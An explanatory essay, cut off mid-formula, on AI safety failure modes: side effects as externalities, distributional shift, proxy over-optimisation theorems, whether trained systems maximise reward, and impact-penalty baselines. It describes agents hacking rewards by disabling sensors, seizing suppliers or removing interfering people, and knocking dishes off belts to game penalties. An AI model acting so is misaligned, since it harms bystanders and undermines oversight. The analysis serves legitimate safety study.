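# Negative Externalities and Distributional Shift as Failure Modes of Maximising Agents

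## Scalar objectives, externalities and distributional shift: the basic ideas

Negative externalities and distributional shift are two ways an artificial agent that pursues a fixed measure of success can do harm that nobody intended. A negative externality is harm that the agent causes to people outside its arrangement with whoever it works for, and that it does not take into account when deciding what to do. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in deployment. The first idea comes from welfare economics and the second from statistics.

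In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate both negative externalities and distributional shift. In their example of an externality, the robot knocks over a vase in its path because that is quicker than going round it and its score counts only the cleaning. In their example of distributional shift, the robot has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, and it keeps using them in an office, where they cause a lot of harm. Neither accident requires the robot to intend harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with far larger harms, starts from the same observation that an optimisation process may favour damaging actions because its criterion fails to account for the damage.

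### Agents, objectives and principals

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually over many steps. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. A *scalar objective* is a single number, computed from what happens, that developers build or train the agent to make large. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, that number is the total reward. A *maximising agent* picks the available actions that make its objective largest.

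A maximising agent searches a set X of feasible courses of action for the x with the highest score f(x). Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) describe all optimisation this way in *Rethinking Optimization*, whether in economics, engineering or machine learning. Constraints may shrink X, but anything that appears in neither f nor the constraints cannot change which x scores highest.

Suppose the robot earns one point for each mess it clears and loses a hundredth of a point for each second it spends. It would lose 0.03 points by taking a three-second detour round the vase and none by breaking it, so it breaks the vase. It would do the same to save a tenth of a second, whether the vase were a jam jar or an heirloom, because the reward doesn't include the vase's value. Designers who think of the vase beforehand can subtract ten points for breaking it, but they would also have to think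 of the electrical socket the robot might short out and the walls it might damage. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can find and penalise every such disruption.

The people around the robot care about much more than the number of messes. *True utility* is the value of an outcome when everything the affected people care about is counted. Nobody knows how to write that function down, so designers give the agent a *proxy objective*, a number that stands in for what people want and usually covers only part of it. Sometimes the designer forgot the rest, but often measuring it would take too long. For example, a designer could assess how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the office, or check whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Only the dirt check is quick enough to run on every training example, and it misses the shorted socket.

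The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from economics and the law of agency. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that designing rewards for AI systems closely resembles the economists' principal–agent problem. In that problem, a principal sets incentives for an agent whose actions are hard to observe, and a measurable stand-in for the principal's goal can lead the agent away from that goal.

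The word "objective" is ambiguous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between the criterion that developers use in training, the instruction that a user gives in deployment, and the objective that best describes what the deployed system does. These can differ, and a learned policy may differ considerably from the ideal one for its training criterion. The reasoning about the vase therefore applies to systems whose behaviour an objective usefully describes, and is not evidence that every AI system has a stable objective.

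### Side effects and negative externalities

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou described a case in which one person, A, provides a paid service to another, B, and in doing so harms other people who cannot obtain compensation. Pigou wrote that factory smoke in large towns inflicts "a heavy uncharged loss on the community", including spoiled vegetables, laundry and extra artificial light. By 1960, when Coase published *The Problem of Social Cost*, the smoking factory was "the standard example" of such harm.

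A factory owner can harm the neighbours without malice. An owner who maximises profit raises output until the next tonne adds nothing to profit. The last few tonnes therefore add almost nothing to profit, but their smoke still dirties the neighbours' washing. Pigou called the return to the investor the private net product and the return to everybody, harms included, the social net product. Self-interest pushes up the private net product, but it serves the social net product only where the two coincide. A better contract would not help, because the harm falls on neither party to it, so Pigou turned to taxes.

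Nokhiz and colleagues apply the idea to optimisation, where an externality is an effect on third parties, good or bad, that the objective function does not reflect. A *third party* is anyone affected by the agent who is neither its principal nor represented in its objective. One of their examples is a company that assigns its staff time slots at the water cooler. This reduces waiting times, but also the informal talk that helped people work together. Although the staff work for the company, they bear an externality if the objective leaves out their interests.

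Let P be the value of an outcome to the principal and T its value to third parties, and take true utility, as a simplification, to be the sum U = P + T. The agent maximises a proxy f. The principal does not get what they wanted if f differs from P, and third parties can be harmed if P differs from U. Even if an engineer made f match P exactly, the agent would still ignore T unless the principal cared about it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes this objection in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) to what he calls "single-single" alignment, the matching of one agent to one person's goals. His example is an agent that runs an online business and, without any misuse by its owner, engages in unfair price discrimination or buys products with an egregious environmental impact.

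A *side effect* is a change the agent makes to the world that is not part of its task. It differs from an externality, although the two often coincide. Some side effects are welcome, as when a lamp at the door of a private house, in one of Pigou's examples, also lights the street. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and remark that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". They still expect side effects to be bad on average, because a disturbance tends to move the world away from a state that may reflect what people prefer. This argument is persuasive for an office, which people have arranged to suit themselves, but weaker for a place whose present condition suits hardly anyone.

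The proxy also misses some externalities. If a principal tells an agent to send a million advertising messages, sending them is the task, not a side effect. A rule against side effects would therefore allow all of them, even though each recipient suffers a small harm that nobody's objective includes.

It also matters who bears the loss, because that affects whether anyone corrects the robot. If the vase belongs to the office manager who runs the robot, the manager finds the pieces and changes the robot's settings or sends it back. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) cites a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The owner would very likely notice. The paper also describes a hypothetical autonomous car, carefully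 tested for yielding to pedestrians, that drives through puddles without slowing down and soaks people on the pavement. The trip goes well for the passenger and ends sooner. The pedestrians have no contract with the passenger, may not know whose car it was, and cannot switch it off.

A principal tends to notice and correct their own losses, but usually learns of a third party's losses only through a court, a regulator or a loud complaint. This is only a tendency, since a harsh cleaner might weaken a carpet for a year before the manager noticed, and a factory's neighbours can make themselves heard.

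*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a software agent that orders a consumable. The order affects the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the product is safety-critical, the risk that workers run. None of these parties took part in the delegation that authorised the order. A bad order is hard to trace because the vendor's web page, the retrieval step that admitted the page, the model, the agent's purchasing authority and the review cycle all contributed to it. Not all of the order's effects are externalities in Pigou's sense, though. He argued that when a better method of production lowers prices, the buyers' gain balances the old producers' loss, so society as a whole is no poorer. The rival's lost revenue looks like a transfer of this kind, but the workers' risk does not.

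### Distributional shift

Let p₀ be the *training distribution*, the frequencies with which different situations occur in training, and p* the *deployment distribution*, their frequencies in actual use. Distributional shift means that p₀ and p* differ, and some difference is normal. Developers typically have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p*, so they cannot directly measure how well the agent performs after release.

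Amodei and colleagues want a system in this position to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Systems in 2016 often failed to detect their own poor performance. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones and was often highly confident in its mistakes. An agent controlling a power grid might similarly conclude, with high but misplaced confidence, that a region was short of electricity, and overload the network. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, later drew attention to "competent errors", in which a system remains capable but pursues the wrong goal, as when a digital assistant successfully pays for a flight but books the wrong destination.

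A distribution over situations x and right responses y has two parts: p(x), how often each situation occurs, and p(y|x), which response is right in that situation. Under *covariate shift*, only p(x) changes between training (p₀) and deployment (p*), so p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). For example, a robot trained in offices with mostly hard floors may be deployed in one with mostly carpet. Coffee on a carpet needs the same treatment as before, but it occurs more often. In principle, developers can compensate by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), which makes carpet examples count for more. This method becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, because a few rare examples then carry nearly all the weight.

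With the harsh cleaning materials, p(y|x) itself has changed, because a stain on the floor should be cleaned with them in the factory but with something milder in the office. Reweighting the factory examples won't help, since the correct answer in every one of them is wrong for an office.

Which kind of change has occurred depends partly on what the agent can perceive. If its sensors report only "stain on floor", the right response to the same x differs between the two buildings. If another sensor distinguishes offices from factories, the right response to each full description may stay the same while the frequencies of those descriptions change. The robot still has no office examples to learn from, and an office may contain things entirely new to it, such as a pet, which it might try to wash with soap. Unlabelled deployment data cannot show whether p(y|x) has stayed the same, because they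 do not include y. Amodei and colleagues regard this as a particular problem for safety because the assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged can fail without any sign.

### Where the fault lies

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first category, which includes negative side effects, the designer specified the wrong objective. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or can consult someone who does, but cannot evaluate it often enough, so the agent extrapolates badly from a small sample. In the third, the objective is right but the agent learns inadequately because the data are poor or the model is too simple. This last category includes failures under distributional shift and dangerous experiments during learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

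One can tell the two failures apart by imagining a robot with perfect beliefs and unlimited data. It would still break the vase, because doing so gets the highest score. It would not use the harsh cleaner if its objective counts damage to the office. Reward hacking differs from both failures in that the agent exploits the measure itself, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no messes disables its own vision.

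The proviso about damage to the office shows how easily the categories overlap, and Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a side effect does not necessarily mean the objective was wrong. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The objective was sound, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds, which their developers later added. Another case is harder to classify. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner seized the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after such machines went into homes in Asia. The accident can be attributed both to an objective that rewarded picking up dirt and left out people, and to training and testing that had not covered people sleeping on the floor.

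Wrong objectives and distributional shift can therefore act together. If an objective omits things that were never at risk in training, the omission can start to cause harm once the agent is deployed where it can damage them. A correction that worked in training, such as a learned penalty for damage, can also fail when the agent meets kinds of damage or victims that were absent from the training examples.

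## Why maximising an incomplete objective harms what it leaves out

The cleaning robot breaks a vase in its way. Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, made a more general claim about whatever an objective leaves out. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may find the result highly undesirable if they care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched, including his food, turned to gold.

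Maximising an incomplete objective often harms what it leaves out, but not always, because an agent has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its score. For example, a courier firm might score its route-planning program only on parcels delivered per day. The program would leave the colour of the vans alone, since repainting them delivers no parcels, but it would cut the drivers' breaks to the legal minimum, since drivers make no deliveries while they rest.

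Writing everything people care about into the objective would remove the problem, but Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees very little chance that people can do this completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as the game of Go. If he is right, nearly every objective we give an agent in practice is incomplete, so we need to know how much harm the omissions cause.

### A model with scarce resources

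In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's claim. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a human cares about. Her utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. She cannot list all L attributes for the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare her to people drafting a contract, who never cover every eventuality because they overlook things and because drafting takes effort. She therefore gives the agent a proxy objective Ũ that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of them.

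A function C, which also rises with every attribute, represents scarcity. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so increasing one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The agent starts from some initial state, changes the world gradually while satisfying the constraint, and in the long run maximises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the agent as a black box.

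They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles at a final state s*, every omitted attribute k is at its floor in that state (s*ₖ = bₖ).

Suppose that an omitted attribute k is still above its floor at s*. Lowering k slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k, but it reduces C, which leaves room under the constraint to raise one of the attributes in the proxy. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s*, which contradicts the assumption that the agent maximises the proxy.

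Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the law guarantees drivers generous breaks, a program that cuts breaks to the legal minimum does little harm. How much people lose depends on how low the minimums are and what the agent gets in exchange.

### Output and clean water

Let A be a plant's output and B its neighbours' clean water, where neither can be negative. Both draw on the same resources, so A² + B² can be at most 100. True utility is A + B. The operator gives an agent control of the plant with A as its proxy objective. The agent trades all the clean water for more output, moving along the edge of what is possible from (A, B) = (2.8, 9.6) to (10, 0).

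| Output A (the proxy) | Neighbours' water B | True utility A + B | Water lost per extra unit of output, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 | – |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.15 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

At first, output is scarce and water plentiful, so an extra unit of output uses only half a unit of water, and utility rises from 12.4 to 14.14. Beyond the midpoint, each extra unit of output uses more than a unit of water. The last step gains 0.4 units of output for 2.8 units of water, or seven units of water per unit of output, and the agent still takes it because the proxy gives water no weight. Utility ends at 10, lower than at the start. *Over-optimisation* is the stretch after the peak, where raising the proxy further lowers true utility.

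The operator sees output rise in every row and cannot tell from those figures where utility peaked. An operator who judges the agent by its output record therefore has more reason to trust it at (9.6, 2.8) than at (6, 8).

The neighbours, by contrast, lose from the first step. They lose 1.6 units of water while total utility is still rising, and by the end they have lost 9.6 so that the operator could gain 7.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write about a single human whose values the proxy only partly covers, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Their theorems apply to the plant if U counts the neighbours as well as the operator. But in their model the person who chooses the proxy also bears the loss, whereas at the plant the neighbours bear it.

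### How low utility can fall

At the plant the damage stops at a utility of 10, because water cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which utility can fall as low as one likes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if pushing the proxy as high as it will go brings true utility down to u or lower in the long run. (If the proxy keeps fluctuating and never settles at its limit, utility need only keep returning to such levels.) They prove that these two statements are equivalent:

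- The set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u.
- For every u, every continuous rising proxy on fewer than L attributes and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold β such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < β.

"Compact" here means that the set of states that are both possible and reasonably good includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. A large enough change in any direction therefore makes the world either impossible or bad. The harm also requires that at least one omitted attribute can get very bad before it reaches its lower limit.

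The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. On a compact region, the proxy reaches a maximum at some state m. Lowering an omitted attribute from its level at m frees room to raise an attribute in the proxy. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state is possible and scores higher than m, and so higher than every state in the region. An agent maximising the proxy must therefore leave the region, and every possible state outside it has a utility below u. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the region is not compact, there is a proxy that an agent can maximise while utility keeps returning to u or above.

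Changing the plant example shows that the same objective can do more harm when the floor on water quality is lower. Let B now measure water quality, with zero for water that is barely fit to drink and negative numbers for worse contamination, and let the constraint be A²/10 + B ≤ 10. The plant's highest possible utility is 12.5, with an output of 5 and water quality of 7.5. If B cannot go below −30, an agent that maximises output stops at A = 20 with a utility of −10. If B can go to −80, the agent reaches A = 30 and utility falls to −50. With no floor on B, utility has no lower limit.

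Compactness fails when the rate of exchange never gets worse. If the constraint were A + B ≤ 10 and water could fall without limit, the agent could drain it for ever. Total utility, as defined in the theorem, would stay at 10 because each unit of lost water would bring a unit of output, even though the operator would have taken everything from the neighbours. A sum of utilities does not measure who holds what, so even a proof that utility stays high would not show whether third parties are safe.

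To say when the set is compact, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the extra utility from a little more of the attribute per unit of the scarce resource it uses. The set is compact if every attribute's sensitivity declines towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that C always rises at some minimum rate. Sensitivity declines when people get less out of each further unit of a good, or when each further unit takes more of the resource to provide. Both are common in ordinary economic life.

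### Freezing the rest, or checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider ways to avoid this harm. In the first, the agent must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. The human can then use her own utility function as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. Because those attributes don't change, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

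This rule prevents the loss at the plant, but it can also prevent the gain. At (2.8, 9.6) the plant is already at its limit, so keeping the water fixed also keeps output fixed, and utility stays at 12.4 when it could have reached 14.14. If the plant had started at (2, 6), with idle resources, the agent could have raised output to 8 without touching the water, and utility would have risen from 8 to 14. The rule also requires the agent to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate the rule by penalising changes to the environment as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

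Another approach is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the agent a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent might drain the river between two checks for a tiny gain in output. Against the worst possible agent, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, one that destroys nothing needlessly and puts everything it takes from the omitted attributes into those in its proxy.

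Theorem 3 applies to such an agent. Suppose the human builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, and there is no tie for last place. Then there is a neighbourhood of the current state in which every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because the agent moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. At (2.8, 9.6) the sensitivity of output is 1/(2 × 2.8), about 0.18, and that of water is about 0.05, so output is the right proxy. At (9.6, 2.8) the figures are reversed, so the operator should tell the agent to maximise clean water.

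The guarantee holds only within the neighbourhood, so the agent must move slowly enough to travel less than the neighbourhood's radius between checks. From (6, 8), where utility is 14, it can move about 2.8 units along the edge of what is possible before utility drops back below 14. If the operator checks once a month, an agent that moves two units a month will have raised utility by the next check, while one that moves four will have lowered it. The safe distance shrinks closer to the peak. From (7, 7.14) it is only 0.2 units, so the checks have to become more frequent, or the agent slower, just as the time comes to change the proxy.

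In theory the two methods work better together. If the proxy at each check covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. This result requires the demanding assumptions of both methods, as well as a concave U and a convex C.

Regular checks depend heavily on the person who makes them. She has to be able to change the proxy, so the agent must not interfere. She has to know which attributes matter most at the moment, which is easier than writing down all of U but still impossible for an attribute nobody has noticed. She also has to care about those attributes. An operator who reads only the output meter will renew the same proxy every month while the river runs dry. When the omitted attribute matters to third parties, the human in the model has to be someone who considers their interests, such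 as a regulator or an operator whom the neighbours can hold to account.

### Where the argument fails

Both theorems assume that every attribute competes with every other, since C rises with all of them. Many real quantities do not compete, and an incomplete objective is safe as long as the things it omits are independent of the proxy or rise with it. If the plant cooled its machines in a sealed loop, its output would not affect the river. If it were a brewery that drew its water from the same stretch of river as the neighbours, its output would depend on clean water, so an agent that maximised beer would have a reason to keep the river clean even though its objective omits it.

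The theorems also describe the long run and give no timescale. At the original plant, an agent too weak to push output past 7.07 only does good. This may explain why people use incomplete objectives every day without disaster. A weak optimiser's good record is therefore poor evidence about how a stronger one would behave with the same objective, because the stronger one may push past the peak.

The theorems do not apply to a bounded target either, because they assume a proxy that always rewards more of what it measures. If the operator orders 8 units of output and no more, the agent has no reason to continue to (10, 0). It may stop at (8, 6), where utility is 14. But (8, 0) meets the target just as well, so the order removes the incentive to use up the neighbours' water but does not prevent the agent from doing so.

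The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out a further problem with bounded targets. Suppose an agent makes widgets and its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number produced, so that it does best at exactly 15. Production in the real world varies, because machines break and deliveries come late. The agent's expected utility is then

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The agent can bring the last term to zero by making 15 widgets on average, which is harmless. It can then still improve its score by pushing the variance of production towards zero, which is an extreme target even though 15 widgets is not. Ordinary production never has a variance that low, and getting there could mean building spare capacity, taking control of suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

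The argument is correct, but the incentive it identifies is limited. If the variance starts at 1, perfect control gains the agent at most one point, whereas an agent that maximises output can always gain from another unit. Even a small penalty for resource use in the objective would outweigh the last improvements in reliability. But the penalty applies only to resources that the objective mentions, so the agent could still use the neighbours' water without penalty as a reserve against dry weeks.

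### Do trained systems maximise anything?

The discussion so far has concerned agents that maximise a proxy, but researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning generally does not. In his account, reward changes a system during training by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen whatever in the robot recognises rubbish and picks it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

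Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. His essay covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without building a model of the world, although he thinks the main lessons hold more widely. He says he has not analysed what happens when developers start from a language model pretrained on text.

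Developers keep the systems that score well, but Turner argues that these systems need not aim at a high score. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, he points out, and did not produce animals that try to maximise it. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that accompanies reward in training. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, a developer who selects for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red things.

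One counter-argument is that a system that understands its situation well could get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by doing the intended task, whenever the two differ. Training would then favour systems that do so. Turner expects that a system would settle on something correlated with reward, such as tidying up, before it learned to choose actions this way. Neither side can settle the question by argument alone, because the answer depends on what a given training process happens to reinforce first.

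The harm to things the objective omits does not depend on the answer. Suppose the plant's owner tries a hundred control programs, each a fixed list of valve settings, and keeps the one with the highest output. None of these programs aims at anything. If discharging waste into the river raises output, the winning program very probably does so. This also follows from Turner's own principle that selecting for reward selects for whatever accompanies it, which at this plant includes dirty water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat their agent as a black box, so the owner's search can take the place of the maximising agent in their model.

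Turner's objection reduces how much one can infer. The theorems assume that the proxy approaches its highest possible value, and the owner's hundred programs may include none that gets near (10, 0). A trained policy can end up anywhere in the table, including above the row where utility peaks. The objection also affects predictions about behaviour in new places. A maximiser moved to another town would look for whatever resources it could use up, whereas a policy that had only learned to open a certain valve would keep opening it, and the results would depend on the new river.

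The theory of rational choice gives another reason to expect maximisers. As Russell recounts, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent can be viewed as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain conditions. One of these is transitivity, which means that if an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it must also prefer tea to juice. An agent that preferred juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. Writers on AI have used such *coherence arguments* to conclude that advanced systems will pursue goals.

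Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputes that conclusion. A reply to him, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, reconstructs his argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. For example, a machine that spins on the spot maximises a function that scores spinning highest. The reply accepts this logic but says Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, though her title indicates that she claims a force toward goal-directed behaviour, not a strict implication.

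Shah's point means that we can't deduce from rationality alone that an agent will drain a river, because the utility function that describes its behaviour might have nothing to do with output. The case for expecting harm has to rest on how people build and choose these systems. The example of the hundred programs applies when people choose systems by their results but measure only some of those results.

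### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Social media companies choose ranking algorithms in much this way, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use one as an example. They give a recommender system four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking and optimises only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and it eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers pick. These results come from a model and use no data from real users.

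Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The algorithm selected tweets by predicted engagement, which covers actions such as clicks, replies and likes. The researchers compared its selections with a baseline that shows the newest tweets first, and asked users what they thought of the tweets. They pre-registered the audit, recording their plan in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses to suit the data.

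Compared with the baseline, the algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said this content made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. The direction of these effects fits the theory's prediction. A feed has limited room, so each tweet displaces another, and the ranking did worse on things that engagement does not measure. Hostile tweets may also harm outsiders, because the people they target may not be among those who read them.

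The evidence is weaker on how much harm the ranking did. The audit compares two rankings and does not track one as it is optimised further, so it cannot show a peak followed by a decline. The finding about preferences concerns political tweets, and users may have liked the algorithm's other choices. Readers who reported feeling worse about the other political side did not necessarily harm anyone on it.

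The chronological baseline may itself reflect some of the engagement ranking's effects. In *The Myth Of AI*, part of the same online discussion as Russell's remark, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained that recommendation systems learn from people whose choices they have already influenced, so nobody can tell measurement from manipulation. A chronological feed gives researchers a comparison, but not the untouched population Lanier wanted. Twitter's users had already spent time with the engagement ranking, which may have affected whom they followed and what those people had learned to post. If so, the audit may have understated the ranking's effects.

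Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences instead of their engagement. It showed less angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have reinforced content that agreed with users' existing views. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers would have replaced one incomplete proxy with another, and diversity could now be the attribute that declines. Milli and colleagues recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences. This would take better account of readers, but the ranking would still have no term for the people whom the hostile tweets are about.

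## Penalising an agent's impact on the rest of its environment

A designer who replaces one incomplete proxy with another still has to decide what to include in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule of leaving every omitted attribute unchanged prevents the loss, but an agent that obeyed it strictly could do almost nothing, since even crossing a room changes something. An *impact penalty* softens this rule by subtracting from the objective an amount that grows with how much the agent changes its environment. The designer does not have to specify which changes are bad.

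Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and β is the weight of the penalty. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state of the world and the *baseline* s′, the reference state for measuring change.

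The weight β lets the agent cause some damage when the task is worth it. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by walking a little further, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the penalty for breaking it exceeds the value of saving a few steps, but it still breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

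### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if nothing else in the environment changes. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using a small simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent lowers its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. A penalty meant to prevent side effects thus encourages *interference*, in which the agent stops a change that somebody else is making.

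The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken at the end of the belt, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from then on. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, because the agent undoes the good result of its own task.

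The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, at the moment it earns the reward. From then on the baseline contains a rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it later breaks, it also breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this with *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the two futures.

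They tested the baselines on agents that learned by trial and error, and scored each agent from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. With the starting state as baseline and a measure of lost options (described below), the restaurant score fell to 0. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty scored 0 on the vase. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. The stepwise baseline did well on both tests. The inaction baseline also did well on both when the penalty counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so creates no penalty for the agent to offset.

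In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a case that the stepwise baseline gets wrong even with rollouts. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for opening the door, because the rollout from that moment ends with a broken vase. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the baseline already includes a broken vase and the agent has no incentive to close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing the actual world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the beginning.

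That comparison led to offsetting in the 2018 experiments, and the 2020 experiments did not include the vase on the belt. Neither baseline distinguishes between effects the agent should undo, such as the door left open as a by-product of its errand, and effects it should preserve, such as the rescue of the vase, which was the purpose of its task.

Doing nothing is not always harmless, either. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Since the crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the penalty does not discourage the agent from spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. The baseline can also change over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a person acting without an AI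 adviser as its baseline, and acknowledges that people's unaided competence declines with disuse. Researchers have not settled on one baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise version.

### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get there, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and 0 if it cannot get there. The *unreachability* of the baseline state s′ₜ from the current state sₜ is then 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

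*Relative reachability* also takes the size of the damage into account. It is the average, over all states s in the set S of possible states, of how much harder each has become to reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need not resemble what people want. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the reward

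R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

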